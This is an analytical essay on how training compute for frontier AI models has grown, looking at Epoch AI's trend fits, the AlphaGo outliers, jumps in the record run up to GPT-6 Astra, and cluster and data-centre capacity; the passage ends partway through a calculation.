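Training compute for language models grew faster than the overall trend, at 9.5 times a year, mostly because these models were small in 2017 and were catching up with the largest systems of the day. GPT-3 took about 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-1, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. Developers could raise compute that quickly because bigger runs were already possible and nobody had yet tried them on language. Once language models became the largest models in the field, their compute could grow only as fast as the largest feasible run. The study estimated that this change happened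 around mid-2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021.

The figure of 5.0 for the years since then depends on the choice of fit. It comes from a fit that allowed the growth rate to change but did not allow a sudden jump in compute. Another fit, which also allowed a jump in 2020, described the data about equally well and gave 6.7 times a year. Sevilla and Roldán therefore accept that growth of up to seven times a year is compatible with the evidence.

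To estimate growth for single companies, the study used every model that had ranked among that company's ten largest releases. The intervals for the companies' growth rates overlap so much that Meta's higher rate doesn't show that Meta was growing faster. Using only OpenAI's main GPT models gave a rate of 10.9 times a year, but this estimate was even less certain, with an interval from 4.0 to 62.6, because it rested on only five models.

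The fitted rate barely changes with the number of models counted as "frontier". The study repeated the fit using models that were among the five largest at release, and again for each cutoff up to the twenty largest, and the rate stayed between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year. The published results don't include cutoffs below five, so they have no fit to the record series, which contains only models that were the single largest at release.

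The kind of rule used to select large models affects the estimate far more than the number of models in a top-n rule. The 2022 paper counted a model as large-scale if its compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window, on a logarithmic scale. On the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year, with an interval of 3.4 to 4.0, while the top-ten rule gives 5.3. The two intervals don't overlap, and over 14 years the difference compounds to a factor of about 150. Sevilla and Roldán preferred the new rule because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. Those are sensible reasons, but the printed intervals still leave out the uncertainty from the choice of rule, which is one of the largest sources.

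The estimates also changed after GPT-3. Using data only up to June 2020, training compute was growing 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models. By 2024 the lower rate had risen and the higher one had fallen. A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have chosen any rate from three to seven times a year. As an extra check, the study projected GPT-3's compute forward to the dates of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra at four and five times a year, but those rates were chosen after both models had come out.

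### Testing for a change in the growth rate

A straight line assumes a single growth rate for the whole period. The study compared it with three alternatives:

- A kinked line changes slope at some date τ but stays connected: y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ).
- A discontinuous line can change slope at τ and also jump up or down there.
- A hyperbolic curve gets steeper all the time, and if it continued it would reach infinity at a finite date.

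A more flexible shape always fits at least as well, since it can bend towards the data, so the comparison needs a penalty for flexibility. The study's main yardstick was the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in the fit, n is the number of models, and L is the likelihood, which is higher when the line passes closer to the points. A lower BIC is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence. The study also used cross-validation, fitting the line to nine tenths of the models and testing it on the rest.

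The table gives the BIC of each alternative minus that of the straight line, so a negative number favours the alternative.

| Models | Kinked | Discontinuous | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | +6.2 | +9.5 | +2.7 |
| Frontier models | −37.9 | −44.2 | +36.7 |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | −20.9 | −19.2 | +39.1 |
| All notable language models | +10.5 | +12.1 | +10.5 |
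| Ten largest language models at release | −14.9 | −15.5 | +18.7 |

For frontier models, a trend with either kind of break fits better than a straight line in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. The rate of 5.3 times a year for 2010 to 2024 therefore averages faster growth before about 2018 and slower growth afterwards, and the later rate better describes recent years. The result is also strong evidence that growth at the frontier has not been speeding up all along.

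Notable models show no clear kink in their trend, but that isn't good evidence of steady growth. They typically lie a factor of 60 from the line, and that much scatter would hide a modest kink. Frontier models lie much closer to their line, within a factor of about 5 if the AlphaGo systems are left out, so a kink of the same size stands out. Fitting a kink to notable models anyway gave an interval for the recent growth rate of 3.9 to 107,494 times a year, because some samples put the kink in late 2023, with only a few months of data after it.

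The date of the break is much less certain than its existence. For frontier models without the AlphaGo systems, the kink fell in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Allowing a jump moved it to August 2018. BIC and this bootstrapping also treat the models as independent, but under a top-ten rule each very large model raises the compute that later models need to qualify. The evidence for a break is therefore probably weaker than it appears, though a lead of 20 to 40 points is large enough to allow for that.

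Sevilla and Roldán offer one explanation for the slowdown without much confidence in it. Before about 2018, AI experiments used little of the available computing power, so researchers could scale up quickly on modest but growing clusters. Beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to build.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

The rate of 4.2 times a year since 2018 deliberately excludes two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Both learned Go largely by reinforcement learning, and most of their compute was used to simulate the games that produced their training data. Rahman and colleagues put their training compute at more than ten times that of any earlier model. The next model they found on that scale was Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020. In the data behind the 2022 paper, AlphaGo Zero had the most training compute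 of any model until August 2021, slightly more than GPT-3.

Including the two systems lowers the recent growth rate in the kinked fit from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Over six years, that compounds to a more than fourfold difference in training compute.

One reason to leave them out is that they are of little use for projecting the compute of large language models. Both were game-playing programs that needed so much compute because of a method few others used at the time. Including them may also make the count inconsistent. When developers use one language model to write training data for another, that work usually isn't counted in the second model's training compute. Epoch AI's database has a separate field for it, according to the list of fields published by DataHub, a site that hosts datasets. AlphaGo Zero's simulated games were also training data, but the older estimates included all the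 compute used to generate them.

DeepMind may also have used more compute than it needed for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's next system, reached the same level a year later with an eighth of the compute. That isn't a strong reason to exclude the run, however, because later developers can match most record runs with less compute.

One reason to keep the AlphaGo systems in the data is that DeepMind really did perform the calculations. The trend is meant to track the largest training runs, and removing those that fit it badly will naturally make it smoother. GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as PaLM, the previous largest run, and nobody proposes to drop it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used the same top-ten rule to study costs and kept AlphaGo Zero, which at $600,000 was the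 most expensive run of its time. The AlphaGo systems also look less unusual now that reinforcement learning is a standard part of training language models. The usual estimates of the compute used for reinforcement learning include the answers that the model generates, which play the same part as AlphaGo Zero's games.

Exclusion therefore seems reasonable for a trend in pretraining but wrong for the record series. The dispute affects the growth rate less than the drop from 4.2 to 3.3 suggests, though, because the size of the drop depends on the shape of the fitted line.

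| | Kinked line | Line with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo systems included | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 4.4× (3.7–5.3) |
| AlphaGo systems excluded | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 4.8× (3.8–6.0) |

A kinked line must be continuous, so the two very high AlphaGo points in 2017 raise the start of its later section, and the line needs less slope to reach the models of 2024. If the line can drop after 2017, the later models determine the slope and the AlphaGo systems have less effect on it. The study's main text attributes the 3.3 to the best fit, but in its appendix the discontinuous fit has the better BIC, by about six points, when the two systems are included. That fit gives growth of 4.4 times a year since 2018, even with AlphaGo in the data.

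Epoch AI has since changed the estimates. Its current table of notable models, on its page about growth since 2010, gives 6.5×10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4×10^20 for AlphaGo Master, hundreds of times less than before. The new figures may leave out the simulated games, but Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry explaining them. At these values, the two systems would have ranked fifth and tenth in the table when they were released, so they would no longer be outliers and a new fit would hardly depend on them.

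### The current figure of five times a year

Epoch AI now publishes two main growth rates. The first is for all notable models since 2010, and Epoch AI's page gives it as 4.4 times a year in the text but 4.7 (interval 4.3 to 5.2, from 428 models) in the results table. The second, more prominent rate is on the *Trends in AI* dashboard and is five times a year for frontier language models since 2020. In the version of 5 November 2026, Epoch AI adds that the trend among top-five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

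The dashboard doesn't list the models behind this rate, but Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes the method. It starts with notable models that handle language, keeps those that were among the five largest at release, and drops any from before 2020. The remaining 42 models give a growth rate of 4.8 times a year, with an interval of 4.1 to 5.6.

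For these models, release date accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of compute (an R² of 0.91), compared with 60 per cent for all notable models. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the top-five rule excludes the small models that would lie far below the fitted line.

The description is precise enough for anyone to repeat the fit. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, also gives 42 models, growth of 4.8 times a year and an R² of 0.91. All three numbers match, so the 2025 analysis almost certainly used the same models or very nearly the same. Four of them are from 2025:

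| Model | Developer | Date in the table | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1×10^26 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Meta | April 2025 | 5.2×10^25 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 |

The fitted rate for the other 38 models is 4.5 times a year. The jump in early 2025 therefore raised the rate only slightly, and most of the slope comes from models released up to the end of 2024.

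The fit and Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP use different estimates for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. The list's figure is about a third higher for Grok 3 and less than a third as large for GPT-4.5. Using the list's figures in the fit lowers the growth rate only from 4.8 to 4.7 times a year. The choice of estimate affects the record series more. If Grok 3 took 3.5×10^26 FLOP, then Grok 4 raised the record by over 40 per cent instead of less than 10, and GPT-6 Astra used 2.6 to 2.9 times as much compute as Grok 3. The record since February 2025 would still count as flat, but only narrowly.

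Epoch AI has not published enough to determine which models, if any, it has added since Grok 4. Its September 2026 summary gives a rate of five times a year, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six, which are the 2025 results rounded to whole numbers. The factor of 10,000 is weak evidence of slightly newer data. At five times a year, a 10,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years, so a line that began in January 2020 would end around September 2025.

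Many obvious candidates for the fit have no compute estimate, so they can't be included. The 2025 analysis mentions Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the largest models of its day, but the table has no figure for it or for GPT-5. Gaps at the end of the period matter more than gaps in the middle, because late models have the most effect on the slope.

Adding Astra, at just under 10^27 FLOP, to the 42 models leaves the growth rate at 4.8 times a year, so readers couldn't tell from the published rate whether Astra was included.

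## How a flat record and a rising trend fit together

The fitted growth rate can stay near fivefold a year while the record for the largest training run hardly rises. Other developers' models catch up with the largest one, which raises the most recent data points. The trend is also fitted to many years of data, so two unusual years shift it very little.

### Catch-up with the largest model

Suppose the ten largest models are one at 2×10^25 FLOP and nine at 10^24. The natural average for quantities that differ this much is the geometric mean M, which averages their logarithms:

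log₁₀ M = (25.3 + 9 × 24) / 10 = 24.13

M, the geometric mean of the top ten, is therefore about 1.35×10^24 FLOP. If developers release nine more models of 2×10^25 FLOP over the next fifteen months, these push the smaller ones out of the top ten. M rises to 2×10^25 FLOP, about 15 times its earlier value and a growth rate of 8.6 times a year, while the record stays the same.

Something close to this happened after GPT-4. The figures below compare the ten largest models in Epoch AI's table of notable models on the day of GPT-4's release with the ten largest at the end of 2024.

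| | 15 March 2023 | 31 December 2024 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model (FLOP) | 2.1×10^25 | 5.0×10^25 | 2.4-fold |
| Geometric mean of the top ten (FLOP) | 2.2×10^24 | 3.0×10^25 | 13.5-fold |
| Tenth-largest model (FLOP) | 6.3×10^23 | 2.1×10^25 | 33-fold |
| Largest model divided by the mean | 9.6 | 1.7 | |

The geometric mean grew by about 4.3 times a year, matching the published trend, while the record stayed nearly flat. By the end of 2024, the tenth-largest model had been trained with as much compute as GPT-4. Three of the 2023 models are versions of PaLM that Google had trained further, and counting PaLM only once makes the rise steeper, at about 21-fold.

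Four models in the table reached 10^25 FLOP in 2023. In 2024, twelve models from ten developers did, and eight of those developers had not released a model on that scale before: Anthropic, ByteDance, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Saudi Aramco, xAI and Zhipu AI. None of the twelve used more than 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Some of these estimates come from benchmark scores, but Epoch AI based those for Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and xAI on other evidence and labels them high-precision, so the clustering at this scale is not an artifact of the benchmark-based estimates.

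It also changed which models entered the fit. Amazon's Titan, trained with 4.8×10^24 FLOP, was among the five largest language models when it was released in September 2023. ByteDance's Doubao-pro used five times as much compute as Titan, and more than GPT-4, but did not rank in the top five when it was released in October 2024.

### Why catch-up has to end

An average can't exceed the largest number in it. If R is the record and G is the record divided by the geometric mean, then between two dates

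M₂ / M₁ = (R₂ / R₁) × (G₁ / G₂)

and G can never fall below 1. From March 2023 to December 2024, the 13.5-fold rise was a 2.4-fold rise in the record multiplied by a 5.7-fold narrowing of the gap. What remained at the end was a gap of 1.7. With no new record, growth at 4.3 times a year would have used that up in about four months, and then the average would have had to stop. Grok 3 came out seven weeks into 2025.

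The average can't grow faster than the record indefinitely. Over T years, catch-up can multiply the average's yearly growth by at most G₁^(1/T), where G₁ is the starting gap. For a gap of 9.6, that limit is 3.1 over two years but only 1.25 over ten, and it approaches 1 over longer periods.

The record also cannot grow faster than the top ten indefinitely if new records keep coming at a reasonable pace. Old record-holders stay in the top ten until larger models displace them, so after nine more records, every model in the top ten is at least as large as the model that held the record before them. Over a long enough period, the record and the top ten must therefore grow at the same rate.

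The record can grow more slowly than the average of the leading models for more than a decade. At the end of 2014, the largest model in Epoch AI's table had 53 times the geometric mean compute of the top ten. Over the next ten years, the record grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and the mean by a factor of 4.7. Fits to leading models give higher growth rates than the record does partly because training compute varied much more among those models at the start of the fitted period than it did later.

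Each big jump in the record opens a new gap for other models to close. After Grok 4, the record was 6.8 times the mean of the top ten. A count of models near the record also shows this gap. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counts the notable models released each year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It finds a historical median of three, and its table lists about 20 such models for 2024 but only four for 2025, up to early September.

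Catch-up has probably happened during the second flat stretch too, but nobody outside the companies can measure it well because that table stops in September 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027. If that projection was roughly right, the average has risen a good deal since Grok 4, even if the record has not.

### Residuals and short periods

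Unlike an average, a fitted line can pass above the record, because its height in any year depends on models from all the other years. The distance of one model from the line, on the logarithmic scale, is its residual:

residual = log₁₀(actual compute) − log₁₀(height of the line on the release date)

A training run with a residual of +1 used ten times the compute given by the trend line, and one with a residual of −1 used a tenth of it. Large residuals make growth hard to measure over a short period.

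The factor of about 60 for notable models comes from the mean squared error of 3.27 in Epoch AI's 2024 study. The square root is 1.81, and 10^1.81 is about 60. This assumes the error is in base-10 logarithms, but the study doesn't give the units. If it used natural logarithms, the factor would be e^1.81, or about 6.

The study's interval for the growth rate shows that the figure of 1.81 is in base-10 logarithms, so the factor of 60 is right. The study fitted 333 models, whose release dates have a standard deviation of about 3.3 years. In base-10 units, the uncertainty of the slope is 1.81 / (√333 × 3.3), or 0.030 orders of magnitude a year. This gives a 90 per cent interval of 3.7 to 4.6 times a year, exactly as the study reports. Natural logarithms would give 3.9 to 4.4.

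For models released at a steady r per year over T years, the uncertainty of the slope works out as

σ × √12 / (√r × T^1.5)

where σ is the typical residual. A longer period helps twice over, by adding models and by spreading them out, so doubling it cuts the uncertainty by a factor of 2.8. The next table shows the 90 per cent intervals to expect if compute really grows 4.5 times a year. It assumes 44 notable models a year, the number with compute estimates in 2023, and about eight top-five language models a year, which typically lie within a factor of about 2.2 of their line.

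| Length of data | All notable models | Top-five language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.3× to 16× | 2.6× to 7.9× |
| 5 years | 3.3× to 6.2× | 3.9× to 5.2× |
| 10 years | 4.0× to 5.0× | 4.3× to 4.7× |

Two years of data on notable models isn't enough to tell whether training compute is growing twofold or tenfold a year. Data on top-five models gives a narrower range, but the real uncertainty is wider than the calculated intervals in both cases, because developers react to one another and their models aren't independent.

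In the first flat stretch, for example, seventeen models from GPT-4 to the end of 2024 meet the top-five rule. A line fitted to those models alone rises by a factor of 3.1 a year, with an interval of 1.6 to 5.9. That interval includes both the long-term rate of 4.8 and, at its lower end, the rate of 1.6 at which the record grew between GPT-4 and the day before Grok 3. In December 2024, the evidence from those two years was therefore not enough to tell whether the trend had broken or was intact.

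### Extending the line from GPT-3

The 2024 study projected training compute forward from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP, assuming it grew by a factor of four or five each year. This gave 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP at GPT-4's release date and 4×10^25 to 8×10^25 FLOP at Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. Each model's training compute fell within its projected range.

Those dates were favourable, however, because a record is highest relative to any rising line on the day a new model sets it. The table below extends the same calculation to more dates, including the days just before the jumps.

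| Date | 4× a year from GPT-3 (FLOP) | 5× a year from GPT-3 (FLOP) | Record (FLOP) | Position of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | 1.4×10^25 | 2.7×10^25 | 2.7×10^24 | 5 to 10 times short |
| 15 March 2023, GPT-4 | 1.4×10^25 | 2.7×10^25 | 2.1×10^25 | between the lines |
| 6 December 2023, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 4.0×10^25 | 8.7×10^25 | 5.0×10^25 | between the lines |
| 1 December 2024 | 1.6×10^26 | 4.3×10^26 | 5.0×10^25 | 3 to 9 times short |
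| 16 February 2025 | 2.1×10^26 | 6.0×10^26 | 5.0×10^25 | 4 to 12 times short |
| 17 February 2025, Grok 3 | 2.1×10^26 | 6.0×10^26 | 4.6×10^26 | between the lines |
| 2 September 2026 | 1.8×10^27 | 7.2×10^27 | 5×10^26 | 4 to 14 times short |
| 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 1.8×10^27 | 7.2×10^27 | nearly 10^27 | about 2 to 8 times short |

On 14 March 2023, the largest training run was that of Minerva, one of the extended versions of PaLM. It was about as far behind the fitted trend lines as the record was just before Grok 3, and hardly anyone took that as a sign that scaling had ended. A shortfall of this size seems to be normal shortly before a jump.

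GPT-4 and Grok 3 each brought the record back between the two lines, but this time Astra did not. The record was last between them in early October 2025, when the slower line passed Grok 4.

This test is harsh, though, because GPT-3 was exceptionally large for its time, so a line that starts from it stays well above the line that best fits the field. Refitting the 42 top-five models behind Epoch AI's rate of 4.8 times a year gives the trend's value on any date. For Astra, that value is a forecast 14 months beyond the last of those models. Grok 3 appears here at 3.5×10^26 FLOP, its value in the data for that fit.

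| Model | Height of the fitted line at release (FLOP) | Model's compute divided by the line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.0×10^22 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4 | 4.8×10^24 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 1.5×10^25 | 3.3 |
| Grok 3 | 1.0×10^26 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4 | 1.8×10^26 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.1×10^27 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

On this measure, Astra is almost exactly on trend. Even a line fitted only to the 38 models released by the end of 2024 gives 8×10^26 for Astra's release date, a good forecast over twenty months.

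But the last column has been falling since 2020. Record models used to lie three to five times above the line, while Astra lies on it or slightly below. The decline reflects the same catch-up, as the top five have grown faster than the record and eliminated its lead.

The line gives the compute of a typical top-five model, and Astra only just reaches it. If Astra is the largest model, most of the other recent leaders must therefore lie below the line, and growth among them has slowed since 2025. Otherwise, some company has trained a larger model without disclosing its compute. OpenAI's description of Astra doesn't rule that out, because OpenAI calls the run only its own largest, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

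The known figures don't show which it is. The trend line's value in September 2026 is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 either way, and Astra's compute is more uncertain still. A slowdown among the leading models since 2025 looks more likely than not, but one or two undisclosed runs would be enough to reverse that judgement.

### When a pause becomes a break

If any shortfall can count as a pause before the next jump, no evidence could refute the trend. A usable test has to set in advance how large the shortfall must be and how long it must last. One reasonable rule is that the trend of four to five times a year has broken if the record stays at less than a tenth of the slower line from GPT-3 for twelve straight months.

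Just before the three jumps in the table, the largest shortfall from that line was about a factor of five, so a factor of ten leaves some room for errors in the estimates. Twelve months allows for a model that a company has trained but not yet released, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it.

Neither flat stretch comes close to meeting the rule. In the first, the record fell below the slower line in February 2024 and was a factor of 4.2 below it when Grok 3 arrived a year later. In the second, the record was a factor of 3.6 below the slower line the day before Astra and about half that the day after. The shortfall against the faster line passed a factor of ten, but only for about six weeks in the first stretch and twelve in the second. Both stretches count as pauses, although the record has returned to between the two lines only after the first.

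Some trends would fail this rule. OpenAI's 2018 trend had training compute doubling every 3.4 months. If that trend is started from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, using the compute estimates of the time, the record would have been a factor of ten below it within a year. The gap was even larger a year later, so the trend had clearly broken by autumn 2019.

Each new generation of GPT used to take roughly a hundred times more compute than the last, but that trend has also broken. Transformer notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue it, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Two 100-fold increases from GPT-4 would have taken GPT-6 to about 2×10^29 FLOP, about 200 times as much as Astra. No plausible error in the estimates could explain a shortfall that large.

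Starting the trend line from an exceptional model can cause a false alarm. GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016, used more than 50 times as much training compute as the geometric mean of the top ten. In Epoch AI's current table, the record rose only from GNMT's 6.6×10^21 FLOP to 8.7×10^21 over the following three years. Against a line growing fourfold a year from GNMT, the rule would have indicated a break in August 2019. By the end of that October, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, had cut the shortfall from a factor of 47 to about 4, and GPT-4 later came within a factor of 2.5 of the same line.

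The bigger weakness is that the rule detects a halt much better than a slowdown. If no model exceeded Astra, the record would be a tenth of the slower line's value around the end of 2027, and the trend would count as broken a year later. In the "conservative" scenario of Epoch AI's 2025 projections, developers finish the clusters already under construction and investment then levels off, so the largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion instead of $200 billion. Growth would then depend mostly on better chips, whose performance per dollar improves by about 1.5 times a year according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If the record grew at that pace from Astra onwards, the trend would not count as broken until mid-2029, or until the 2030s if the record tripled each year.

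The fitted slope is better for detecting a slowdown of that kind. By the same formula as before, about two and a half years of top-five models would be enough to distinguish growth of 3x a year from growth of 4.5x. Counting from Grok 3, that would be possible in autumn 2027 if analysts can estimate the compute of enough of those models.

The next large run will give evidence sooner on whether the record is returning to the trend. The 400,000-GPU run that Huang has described could take nearly 4×10^27 FLOP. OpenAI would need to release the resulting model by about April 2027 to bring the record back to the slower trend line. If the model came out in September 2027, a year after Astra, the record would have grown fourfold over that year but would still be about as far below the line as it is now.

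## Why the largest run grows in jumps

A developer can make a training run larger with more chips, faster chips or more time. Extending a run by a week is easy, but chips arrive a whole cluster at a time and get faster a generation at a time. The record would therefore grow in jumps even if spending on hardware grew steadily. Companies have also had enough hardware for a record run and used it for other things, which helps explain the long stretches without a new record.

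### Growth in chips, speed and time

The hardware formula for training compute multiplies the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run, so growth in these factors multiplies too. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the main factors, using models from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest when released.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80 per cent interval | Share of growth |
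|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | about 27% |

The shares are based on the logarithms of the growth rates. The product of the three rates is 3.6 times a year, slightly less than the 4.2 times a year at which total compute grew in the same data. They differ because different models lack different figures. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Utilisation may also have grown about 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models had an estimate of it.

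Chip speed rises when a new generation comes out, and the number of chips rises when a company finishes a new cluster. Among models that were in the top five by size at release, the number of chips accounts for 48 per cent of growth instead of 40. That difference isn't statistically significant, but it fits the idea that the largest runs depend most on an unusually big cluster.

### The clusters behind GPT-4, Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra

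The next table applies the formula to three record runs. The speeds and the first two chip counts come from *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. Reported sizes for GPT-4's cluster range from 20,000 to 25,000 chips.

| | GPT-4 | Grok 3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 24,000 A100s | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs |
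| Peak speed of the cluster (FLOP/s) | 7.2×10^18 | 1.0×10^20 | 2.5×10^20 |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Length of the run | 95 days (leaked) | 130 days (assumed) | 100 days (assumed) |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.4×10^25 | 4.5×10^26 | 8.6×10^26 |

All three results are close to the published estimates, but this is weak confirmation. The 130 days for Grok 3 is just the time the cluster would need to reach Epoch AI's figure, and the 100 days for Astra falls within a range that Infobae gave without a source.

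The table shows where each jump came from. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, the number of chips rose 4.2-fold, their speed 3.3-fold and the length of the run perhaps 1.4-fold, which together increased training compute 19-fold. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 90 per cent of that increase came from more and faster chips. The number of chips has contributed most to growth since 2018, but it hardly changed between Grok 3 and Astra, the latest record. Chips became 2.5 times faster, and the run may have been shorter.

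These calculations estimate the compute a cluster could deliver in a given time, which may be more than a company used. *How to update if pre-training is dead* makes the same calculation for GPT-4.5, assuming three months on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, and gets 3×10^26 FLOP, more than either of Epoch AI's figures for that model. OpenAI may have used fewer chips or less time.

Clusters also grow in large steps because a company has to secure all the chips at once. Nesov puts the full cost of building a system of 100,000 H100s at $4 billion to $5 billion. His figure of about $4 million for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips implies $5.6 billion for 100,000 of them. Infobae estimates that the chip time for Astra's run cost $500 million to $1 billion, at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. A company therefore needs control of hardware worth roughly six to eleven times the cost of the run. It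 can use the cluster for other work afterwards, but few companies can commit that much money, and they don't do so every few months.

### Nesov's account of the first flat stretch

Vladimir Nesov thinks the record stalled after GPT-4 because hardly anyone had a cluster capable of a much larger run. He thinks there was probably no training cluster larger than about 30,000 H100s before 2024. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a collection of his notes, gives the rule of thumb that one H100 performs 10^21 FLOP a month at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would perform 1.2×10^26 FLOP in four months, just under six times GPT-4's compute. They would have needed more than fifteen months for a run the size of Grok 3's.

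The timing of Grok 3 supports him, because the record jumped almost as soon as a much larger cluster existed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 site reached 100,000 H100s around 2 September 2024, and xAI released Grok 3 five and a half months later. If training took 130 days, that left about five weeks for everything else.

Nesov describes this growth as a series of steps two years apart. Peak cluster speed rose about 14-fold from GPT-4's system in 2022 to the 100,000-H100 systems of 2024. It would rise another 11-fold with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. Together, the two steps come to about 160-fold in four years by his rounding, or 12.6-fold every two years. Astra ran on about a quarter of the hardware in his 2026 step, so most of that step is not yet in the record.

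Nesov calculates that the cost of a leading cluster also rises about sixfold every two years. At that pace, a cluster would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he does not consider plausible.

### The largest data centres

Data-centre capacity measures the available hardware more directly. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expresses it in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed at 8-bit precision. The table lists most of the record-holding sites from September 2024 to May 2026. The fourth column shows the compute each site could deliver in 100 days if the whole site worked on one run at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision.

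| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents | Possible run in 100 days (FLOP) | Known record run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 | 3.5×10^26 | 5.0×10^25 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 | 6.9×10^26 | 4.6×10^26 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 1.0×10^27 | 4.6×10^26 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 1.3×10^27 | about 5×10^26 |
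| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.6×10^27 | about 5×10^26 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 2.4×10^27 | about 5×10^26 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 2.6×10^27 | about 5×10^26 |

In Epoch AI's fit, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, or about 11-fold every two years, close to Nesov's 12.6-fold. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates to allow for errors, most of the fits fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, so the two estimates are consistent. They measure slightly different things, because Nesov compares three training systems that he selected, while Epoch AI counts every AI chip at a site, whatever the owner uses it for.

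Compute for top-five language models has grown faster than both rates, at 4.8 times a year. Longer training runs can account for the difference. Epoch AI found that training time for such models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and 3.3 × 1.4 is about 4.6.

The largest site has grown much more smoothly than the largest run. The record for site size was broken eight times between August 2024 and May 2026, and it never more than doubled in one step. An owner can open a site one hall at a time, but a record run appears only when a company devotes a whole cluster to one model and then releases it. If capacity grew 3.3 times a year and companies used all of it for a single model every eighteen months, the record for the largest run would jump sixfold each time and stay level in between.

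### The cost of serving a large model

Developers also have to run their models for users, and each use of a larger model costs more. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argues that this cost helped reverse the growth in model size after GPT-4. Parameter counts had risen from 117 million in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, and continuing that trend would have brought them to almost 10 trillion by the end of 2024. Erdil instead estimates that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

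Neither company had published those numbers, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with a model of what it costs to run language models on Nvidia's H200 chips, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. He accepts that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

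He gives several reasons for the change. Demand after ChatGPT made serving a large part of the total cost, so it became cheaper overall to train a smaller model on more text than would be optimal for training alone. Developers also learned to use a large model to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Research in 2022 had shown that earlier models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Reasoning models added to the incentive to keep models small, because they may generate ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every token the user sees.

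A smaller model needn't take less compute to train, since compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both had versions with 70 billion parameters, and the later one took far more compute because Meta trained it on more text. But text eventually runs short. The largest training sets that Nesov lists from 2025 have 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, 40 trillion tokens give

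6 × (2×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 4.8×10^25 FLOP

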